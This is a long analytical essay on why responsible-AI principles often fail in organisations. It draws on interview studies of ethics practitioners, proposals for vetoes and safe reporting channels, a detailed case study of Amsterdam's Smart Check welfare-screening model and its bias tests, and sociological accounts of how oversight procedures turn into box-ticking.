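Interviews were the main method in this research, used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies observed and questioned people as they worked, and two used controlled experiments. Such research can explain how a concern gets lost, but it can't establish how often that happens or whether a remedy works. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. The research is mostly Western on either figure, and only nine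 studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues left out studies that looked only at public bodies, so a benefits office has to rely on lessons from companies. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review.

Several things have improved since 2019. Until about 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so after a public scandal or an informal chat at work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialist staff, in-house fairness tests and standard documentation, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. Comparing these studies is risky because they sampled different people in different years, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics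 seriously.

The standing of ethical work inside companies has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the latest, report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams are short of staff and time, especially at start-ups. Review boards are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. The number of studies is not a count of companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will naturally hear about them. But practitioners have kept making the same complaint while awareness, tools and job titles have improved, so ignorance was probably never their main obstacle.

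### How a concern gets lost

If an engineer at the company that supplies the renewal tool notices that its mistakes fall mostly on claimants with irregular earnings, she may find that dealing with the problem is nobody's job. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020). Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. One described running into the question "Whose job is this?" Many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models on their way to release.

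Responsibility is also split between companies. The developer of an underlying model may never see the records of the people the model affects, and the firm that builds a product on it may know little about how the developer trained it. To prove her suspicion, the engineer might need claimants' files that only the benefits office holds, and the office might not know to look for a problem.

Even when an employee finds someone to tell about an ethical concern, the launch date may take priority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because, without authority of their own, they have to win over one product team at a time. Most colleagues were friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, senior managers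 set launch dates, and teams often asked for ethical advice only after they had trained the model. A former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch.

Companies also reward what they can measure. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing the platform down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this, partly because the company's data systems weren't built to produce it, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default. He also had three bosses in three months, which is a serious problem for anyone whose influence depends on knowing the right people.

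Some ethics workers avoid the conflict by changing their vocabulary. One rarely said "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This could work well for speech software that misunderstands some accents, because fixing it brings in customers. It is less likely to help the 20 claimants whose payments the renewal tool stops by mistake, because the supplier's customer is the office, which may be satisfied with the tool.

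Objecting can also damage a career. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had left the company where he started the AI ethics work. He had expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced close to a launch, and he saw no protection for himself. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Morley and colleagues found that fewer than two thirds of the practitioners they surveyed felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, or that anyone would listen. Half said they would leave their job if a product's ethics made them uncomfortable. If the engineer resigned, the supplier might lose the only person who knew about the claimants with irregular earnings.

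The last obstacle is the lack of power to stop anything. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" among four common barriers in the literature. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, but generally lacked it. Outside experts are not much better placed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This suggests that few auditors can count on clients following their advice, but not that clients ignore most of it, because the figure includes any auditor with even one ignored recommendation.

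Ali and colleagues invited more than 150 people to take part in their study, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Ethics staff may also blame others when they themselves fail to persuade. But an interview with a director who had no ethics role supports their account. He said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that small teams couldn't audit every product. He also said that he had never noticed a fairness problem near or after a launch, and that such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias.

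Engineers outside ethics teams describe a similar problem. In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) analyse interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency" among all participants, whatever their experience or speciality. The engineers worried about harm and often wanted to prevent it. One thought that all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised".

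### Who may criticise, and what is in scope

Even when an engineer raises an ethical concern, she may be told that it is outside the scope of the meeting. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) recruited three corporate teams and one activist team. Each team played a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics, then compared that discussion with its past ones. People's willingness to criticise depended on who held power in the group and what the group considered within its "scope".

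The supplier's engineer could probably say that the model needs better data about irregular earnings, since improving models is her job. If she asked whether software should ever stop someone's income, her manager could answer that the customer had already decided this. The customer might assume that the supplier had considered it. Each would be describing their own role honestly, but nobody would discuss the question.

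Earlier research cited by Widder and colleagues suggests that checklists and toolkits can narrow scope further, because people start to treat any concern that isn't on the list as illegitimate. Practitioners who helped design the fairness checklist at Microsoft had hoped that an official list would instead protect junior staff who raised a problem. A list probably helps people whose concern is on it and hurts those with other concerns, so any list should include an open question about whether the system should exist.

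Widder and colleagues thought such games were unlikely to change products directly and more likely to help people find colleagues who shared their views, so that they could act together later. Four teams are too few to establish this, but if true, it would matter to the engineer, because a manager can dismiss one objector much more easily than six.

### Whether "gap" is the right word

People who describe a gap between principles and practice imply that practitioners know what the principles require but something prevents them from doing it. In 2020 Schiff and colleagues offered five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an excess of tools. *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) questions the metaphor. People who picture a gap try to bridge it, and the field already has many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks that have not solved the problem. Ruster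 and Davis also did fieldwork with three AI start-ups and, according to *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), concluded that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving".

*The Narrowing of Values*, from the University of Helsinki, gives the example of an AI start-up that began with a long list of principles and had to search for those it could act on. It decided that transparency would make the others possible, then chose to practise it through a register. The start-up worked out what transparency would mean while deciding what to build, rather than carrying out an instruction it already understood.

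The best evidence for the critics comes from a field where commercial pressure is a less convincing explanation for why practice falls short of principles. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who design, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees broadly shared the aim of ending exploitation but disagreed about what it required of them.

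One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be watching the user, so the chatbot had no accounts, recorded no internet addresses, reset after two hours of inactivity and included a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who investigated traffickers on the dark web, wanted to link as much data as possible. This interviewee argued that there was no right to privacy where people were being exploited, and saw strict data protection as a hindrance. The designers thought traceable data endangered victims and the investigator thought it helped to find them, so both could defend their position on ethical grounds. A stronger commitment to ethics would therefore not settle their disagreement.

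Do-Ngoc and Carmel replace the single gap with four points at which a concern can disappear.

| Where the concern is lost | Example from the interviews | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator who combined visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling | Bring in affected people and other professions when defining the problem |
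| Something else outweighs it | A technologist working on supply-chain risk said that revenue had to come first | Record the trade-off, who made it and on what grounds |
| People want to act but can't | A researcher wanted to work alongside a tool's future users but had no money, contacts or mandate | Provide resources and authority, and settle who is responsible |
| A change doesn't last | Tools lapsed after the staff who looked after them had left | Assign people and money to maintain it |

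These are people's accounts of their own work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no trafficking survivors, so no one in the study could say from experience whether the chatbot's caution or the investigator's reach had done more good.

The word "gap" still fits some cases. Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 experts about transparency and explainability at the BBC and found a discernible gap between principles and practice. The word also fits when a bank promises to explain every refusal within ten days and then sends no letters, because everyone can agree on what the bank should have done. It is misleading when people can't agree on what would count as keeping the promise, as with the chatbot and the investigation.

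The difference affects who should have authority. At the bank, almost any honest person with the power to enforce the rule would improve matters. In anti-trafficking work, the kind of system produced would depend on whether the investigator or the chatbot's designer had a veto. An organisation in that position has to decide whose judgement should prevail, and whom that person must listen to first.

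### Training, incentives and outside knowledge

Some writers want the people who build AI to take ethics courses or cultivate professional virtues such as practical wisdom. There is good evidence that practitioners lack skills. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. In another study, people tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, although other data, such as part-time hours, can give much the same information. Practitioners can learn better methods from courses, and Deng and colleagues describe companies where people learn on the job from mentors and peers.

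Vlasceanu and colleagues say that more ethics training for engineers won't fix the problem, because its causes are structural. But one of the five causes they identify is that companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training for. Their evidence therefore counts only against training as a complete remedy. A course might teach the supplier's engineer to test for errors among people with irregular earnings, but it couldn't give her the power to delay the contract.

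Appeals to virtue can also put people at risk. In Morley and colleagues' survey, 24% thought that everyone involved in an AI system should be responsible for its ethics. Morley and colleagues call this an ideal view, but warn that without support from senior managers, people who feel responsible are exposed to retaliation and burnout. The trafficking interviews don't suggest that people lack virtue, since the investigator who dismissed privacy was plainly trying to rescue people.

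Changing incentives addresses more of practitioners' complaints. They told researchers they won support for ethical work when customers asked for it or a law required it, and companies sometimes prepared for a law before it took effect. Putting documentation into performance targets also seems to have kept people working on it. But in finance, recruitment and healthcare, which already had relevant laws, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning anyone with the skills to do it. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance. People who are rewarded for producing documents will mostly just produce documents, so an organisation should reward them for what changes as a result, such as a fall in wrongful suspensions.

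Do-Ngoc and Carmel put more weight on knowledge from outside the team. A researcher they interviewed, who had helped build a screening tool for workers who might be exploited, said that meeting real users could quickly change the project's direction. But the developers still made the decisions. Frontline practitioners wanted the tool to collect photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers listened but refused, because they thought the photographs could put workers in danger. They may have been right to overrule people with more experience in the field, but the workers would have been better placed to judge.

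Outside knowledge also tends to arrive late, and Deng and colleagues add that specialists are expensive and short of time. Few participants in the trafficking study described direct contact with survivors.

### What happened when developers chose the measures

Most of these studies report what people think is wrong, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried a remedy at a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. It held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI, but its AI governance consisted mainly of what one officer, Jarvers, knew and of documents that colleagues rarely looked at.

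In November 2025, eight members of the development team attended a 90-minute workshop during working hours. Jarvers had condensed parts of the EU AI Act into 14 requirements. The developers described what they already did about each one, suggested what else they could do, and charted their suggestions by effort and impact.

The developers already wanted some of what the Act requires. It requires automatic records of a system's activity, which they wanted for tracing errors that customers reported, so one new logging system could serve both purposes. They were already meeting other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. They saw the rest as paperwork. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little impact, and considered the benefit of documentation beyond compliance "negligible".

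After the workshop, some participants were more positive about regulation, and one saw governance less as a "necessary evil". Of the six whose preferences the researchers report, four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on and implement measures together, and two wanted to share the implementation. But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

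This evidence is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The managers already supported the work, the company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, and the participants were answering questions from a colleague whose job was governance. An outsider helped run the workshop and the researchers followed its results for eight weeks, but they had no comparison team. The workshop didn't test what the developers would do if a requirement delayed a release.

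The developers gave risk management a low rating because they valued requirements that helped users or themselves, and thought that formal risk management mostly helped auditors. At the benefits office, though, a formal risk assessment might be the only document that mentions claimants with irregular earnings, who are neither the supplier's customers nor its staff. Someone who speaks for those claimants should therefore help decide whether such a requirement matters, and developers should help decide how to meet it.

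### Arrangements that give someone authority

Nobody has run a controlled test of the arrangements practitioners ask for. The argument for them is that they would remove obstacles that practitioners at many companies keep describing.

The simplest arrangement is to name one person as responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes responsibility as "widely shared but rarely owned". In Morley and colleagues' survey, only 13% of respondents thought that a company's executives should hold any responsibility for ethical design. This is worrying because executives usually control launch dates and budgets. The benefits office could publicly name its head of claims, who is senior enough to overrule the software project's manager. She should answer for what happens to claimants, including the 20 whose payments stop by mistake, rather than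 for whether staff have completed the forms.

The head of claims may also want the tool's savings, so she shouldn't be the only person who can stop it. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. One of the resulting recommendations was to give people at several levels a veto. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour such powers, but spreading the veto makes sense because people at different levels see different faults.

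At the office, any caseworker could stop a single suspension, and the head of appeals could stop all automatic suspensions for ten working days. Only the director could restart them sooner, by answering the concern in writing. During those ten days, the person who wants to continue would have to make the case, whereas the intern had to prove that slowing the platform would pay for itself.

Halting the tool can also hurt people. If it delivered emergency payments as well, switching it off entirely could leave families without food. The office should therefore make sure it can stop suspensions separately, and plan how caseworkers will do the checks by hand in the meantime.

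The mandate of the person with the veto also matters. In the trafficking study, a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' case data with the police because the researcher's unit existed to protect victims. Someone with the same opinion but a different mandate would have found it harder to refuse. The head of appeals should likewise have a written duty to protect claimants, and her pay and promotion should not depend on the launch date.

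Staff who have no veto need a safe way to object. The benefits office could let them report concerns to someone outside the project, require a written reply within two weeks, and forbid the project's managers from penalising them in performance reviews for reporting. Staff should be able to raise any concern, including that the office shouldn't use the tool at all. The supplier's engineers and the workers who label data should be able to report concerns in the same way, since Deng and colleagues found that labellers have few ways to report instructions they think are biased.

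An internal channel for raising concerns won't help if the director is the problem. Morley and colleagues suggest whistle-blowing policies, trade unions and registration with a professional body that holds its members to ethical standards. They admit that unions don't always act ethically, but a union can raise a concern in public without exposing an individual employee. Registration would let an engineer say, as a doctor can, that her profession forbids what her manager wants. Some researchers also want staff to have a way to take concerns outside the company, although it isn't settled whether charities, journalists or some other body should support staff who do this.

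All of this costs money, and the owner should control the budget. Ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study sometimes had to persuade product teams to pay for new data or labels out of project budgets, so they were asking for money from the people whose work they were questioning. The office already knows that caseworkers will need 200 hours a year to check the files the tool flags, which is one of its main costs. It should set those hours aside before it signs the contract and subtract them from the savings the supplier promises.

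## A case followed through: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and tried to follow responsible-AI advice throughout. The alderman for social affairs had the authority to stop the project and eventually did. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who tested the model and interviewed its builders and opponents.

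### The process it was meant to replace

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks irregular. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. This may delay her payments. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

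Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first selection of people to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. In one document, the city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

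Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted applicants' gender, neighbourhood and education as risk factors.

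### How the model chose applications

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate score for each fact about an applicant and adds up the scores, so staff could see how much each fact contributed. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

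Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that the city could explain each score only in statistical terms, which would be little help to an applicant who wanted to challenge her selection. They found Amsterdam more careful than Rotterdam, which had used a more opaque model. But they could not tell why Amsterdam had chosen machine learning, or why it hadn't considered a simple set of written rules.

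If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after that. One enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and an employee from a different department made the decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

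The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice in the old process could carry over into the new one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two more weaknesses in the data. City staff had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

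### Who approved and who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. In late 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. But after two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

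The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. Members considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregular applications, and they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

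The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they still planned to score every applicant. In its account, the city says that citizens played a "crucial role" in development. That is a fair description of their influence on the variables, but the council had advised against having the system at all, and the city kept it and made improvements.

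Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Its members may well have been upset, but the city could have answered the argument about disproportion with figures. It could have published how many people it expected to investigate wrongly, with and without the model, and let the council compare them with the 125 people it hoped to keep out of debt.

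Elected councillors had even less influence before the pilot. They learned about it in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

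The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city judged fairness by comparing the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the model's first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
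|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These percentages are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so they are more useful for comparing the groups than for estimating anyone's actual risk. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. This can easily happen when two groups have different proportions of true cases.

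### Reweighting the data

The developers tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between problems and facts that were common among non-Western applicants.

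This worked on the city's chosen measure. The model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

But Lighthouse Reports found that the last measure in the table became more unequal, and that the model treated full-time parents worse than before, relative to other applicants. Nationality was not one of the 15 inputs, so reweighting could only change how the model used those inputs, which also changed the scores of people in other groups. The city hadn't noticed the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

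Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of this kind of problem. He wrote that a model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or treat migrant women fairly but still discriminate against those in certain postcodes. Nobody can test every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure.

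### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city's account gives April to August and the register gives April to July.

The city had designed the model to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

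Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, since the training data contained far more problem cases than ordinary applications do. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

The city gave a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists' evidence on performance is more detailed because they published the underlying figures, but the city supplied all of those figures and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the joint investigation, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' method notes, the model had fully replaced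 the old process. If it had, there would be no caseworkers' selections from the same months to compare with the model's.

The evidence of bias may really have been "inconclusive," though. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap that large in about one pilot in thirteen. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications for a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

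De Koning's team wanted to test for roughly another 12 months, about as long as it might have taken to collect that many. The alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, instead stopped the pilot in late November 2023. De Zwart had recommended this earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024.

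Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No screening system could meet that condition, and the caseworkers had already failed it, so it could not be used to tell better systems from worse ones. The city could have decided beforehand how large a difference between groups it would accept and how many applications it needed to detect one. It could also have first tested the reweighted model on new applications without letting the results affect applicants, as it had done with the first version.

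### Whether equal burdens were the right aim

The city chose its fairness measure because a wrongful investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. This is a better reason than most organisations give for such a choice. Still, the measure can be equal across groups while applicants who need no investigation face unequal risks. In the data behind the table, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, the burden would be equal by the city's measure. But only people who needed no investigation can be wrongly flagged, and their risk would be about 28% if they were Dutch and 37% if they were not.

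The non-Dutch applicant could fairly say that other people's mistakes are raising her risk. The third measure in the table would have addressed her complaint better, but both it and the measure the city chose depend on the city's judgement of who deserved investigation.

Equality between groups also does not limit the total burden of investigations. The city had a separate goal of investigating fewer people, which the pilot did not meet.

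*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, argues that no measure or technical correction is enough to detect or prevent discrimination. People also have to ask what happens to those a system selects, whether it targets a group that is already marginalised, and whether someone can get a wrong decision corrected in time. On the last question, Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that a system like Smart Check would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

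### Whether the suspicion was justified

Critics of Smart Check had a more basic objection than unequal error rates. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) warns of a high risk of discrimination when governments use algorithms to look for possible offences in areas such as social protection. Amnesty thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all.

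A city that pays out public money has to check applications, and most applicants can accept that. If a caseworker notices that the income on a form doesn't match a payslip, the applicant can explain the difference. But if a model flags her partly because she has had several addresses, that fact may be accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She is under suspicion because she resembles people whose applications had problems. Caseworkers surely rely on such resemblances too, but the model would have applied the same ones to every applicant in the city.

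Weerts explains that under Dutch law, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if its aim is legitimate and the means are suitable and necessary. To be necessary, its benefits must be in proportion to the harm, and no less intrusive method may achieve the same aim. Courts apply this test, as does the human rights institute when it rules on complaints, but anyone can use it to think about Smart Check.

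Preventing debt is a legitimate aim. The model was suitable only if it worked, and according to the journalists' figures, it found problems no more reliably than caseworkers did. If those figures are right, the city had no benefit to weigh against even a small inequality. It is also doubtful that the model was necessary, since the city could have tried gentler ways to prevent overpayments. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who contact people personally. Weerts suggested in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

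Whether a flagged applicant could reasonably reject the system depends on which version she faced. If Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer people would have gone through a pointless investigation and fewer would have fallen into debt. An applicant it wrongly flagged would have had a real complaint, but caseworkers would have wrongly flagged more people. She could still have objected that the city had never seriously tried a simpler method. The pilot version is much easier to reject. By the journalists' figures, it exposed more people to investigation without sparing anyone else a comparable burden, so the city had little justification to offer someone who had to hand over her bank statements needlessly.

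### Two readings of the ending

Many critics see Smart Check as a failure of responsible AI itself. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a city that followed every piece of advice and still ended up with a system that was biased and no more effective than its staff. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. De Zwart agrees that the city used all the recommended tools, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but says it still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

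But the city did not follow all the usual advice. It told councillors late and went ahead after welfare recipients' representatives had asked it to stop. The case is therefore weaker evidence against responsible AI in general than against a version that lets affected people change a system's inputs but not its purpose.

The more favourable reading is that the procedure worked because it allowed the city to reject the system. De Koning says the city took a scientific approach, to "see if it was going to work", and the record largely supports him. Staff tested the model before it could affect anyone, published what they were doing, gave journalists their code and ran a limited pilot. When the results were poor, the city gave up a project that people had worked on for years. Ethics staff at technology companies rarely describe anything similar.

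The project ended because of a test on real applications and because a politician, Groot Wassink, would have had to defend the results. Deloitte and both of the city's privacy advisers had supported the project, and the team working on the model wanted 12 more months. The impact assessments had not stopped it either. Meuwese and colleagues note that the Dutch human rights assessment leaves the final weighing of values to the organisation. Groot Wassink later told councillors that other parties "would have rightly criticized" him if he had continued with a biased algorithm. The childcare scandal had made that criticism easy to imagine, and an official in a city without such a history might have given the team the extra time.

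Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds the decision difficult partly because the city went back to caseworkers whose selections were also biased, according to its own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Some extra caution about a model is justified, because a city can expand its use quickly and its errors may be harder to correct, but that doesn't excuse leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

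A letter from the city government, Gemeente Amsterdam (2020), shows that councillors had asked about bias in how welfare applications were handled before the model existed. After the pilot, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do.

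The Participation Council no longer exists. The city executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). An ordinance provides for a new advisory council of welfare recipients and their representatives, which may give unsolicited advice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). It could start by requesting the overdue report on caseworkers, and could also take up de Zwart's suggestion that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

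## How procedures turn into box-ticking and how to detect it

Amsterdam's live test mattered because a politician who could stop the project read the results and acted on them. Many organisations carry out similar reviews that never affect a decision, though often nobody intends this. Social scientists developed several explanations decades before the first AI guidelines, mostly by studying schools, employers and auditors.

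### Structures that outsiders expect

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations keep procedures that seem to do little for their work because outsiders expect them. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum looks like a proper school, so it attracts pupils and public money. But following every outside expectation would disrupt daily work, so the organisation keeps the formal structure while its staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can last for years without anyone lying, because people avoid inspecting the work closely and trust their colleagues to do it well.

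Suppose a ministry pays for AI only at benefits offices that have an ethics board. One office appoints a board, which meets every three months and sends its minutes to the ministry. The supplier updates the AI tool for renewing benefits every week but never sees the minutes, so even sincere and lengthy discussions by the board cannot affect the tool.

New York City's rules for its own agencies have a similar weakness. Every year the agencies must report their algorithmic tools to the city's technology office. City of New York (2025) counts 46 tools at 14 agencies in 2023, and notes that the law gives the office no power to make agencies remove bias. In 2026 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesman for the technology office replied that the office's latest report had listed a record number of tools (City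 & State, 2026). A longer list helps people find out which tools exist, but the city can lengthen it without improving any of the tools.

Decoupling isn't always permanent, since some technology companies' accessibility lists did eventually delay releases.

### Organisations that help define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to each other as the proper way to comply. Edelman acknowledged that some of these structures reduced discrimination, but judges gradually came to treat them as evidence that an employer had acted fairly, often without checking whether they worked. Employers therefore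 helped decide what obeying the law meant.

Something similar could happen to human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A supplier might sell benefits offices a screen where a caseworker presses a button to approve each suspension of payments. If hundreds of offices buy it and consultants call it best practice, a court may accept pressing the button as oversight. But a caseworker who reviews 300 suspensions an hour has 12 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to notice that the wages in a file belong to somebody else.

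Symbolic compliance, which Edelman described, is harder to correct than decoupling because the standard itself becomes easier to meet. An organisation whose practices are decoupled from its policies still falls short of a standard that outsiders could enforce.

### Audits that check the records

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's controls instead of its work. They can't watch everything staff do, so they check that policies exist, the right people have signed and somebody has kept the logs. Organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit, which takes time away from the work the records describe.

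An auditor at the benefits office might check 50 suspensions to confirm that a caseworker signed each one before the payment stopped. All 50 could pass even if the caseworkers had signed whatever the tool proposed. To detect this, the auditor could give ten of the files to another caseworker, without the first decision, and see whether the two decisions match. She could also phone the claimants. Both tests cost more than looking for signatures, so a client that pays for the cheapest audit is unlikely to get them.

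Papademas and colleagues warn that organisations that rely too heavily on audits, without considering ethics during design, may deal with problems superficially at the end. Records are still necessary because the auditor needs them to choose her ten files.

### Measures that become targets

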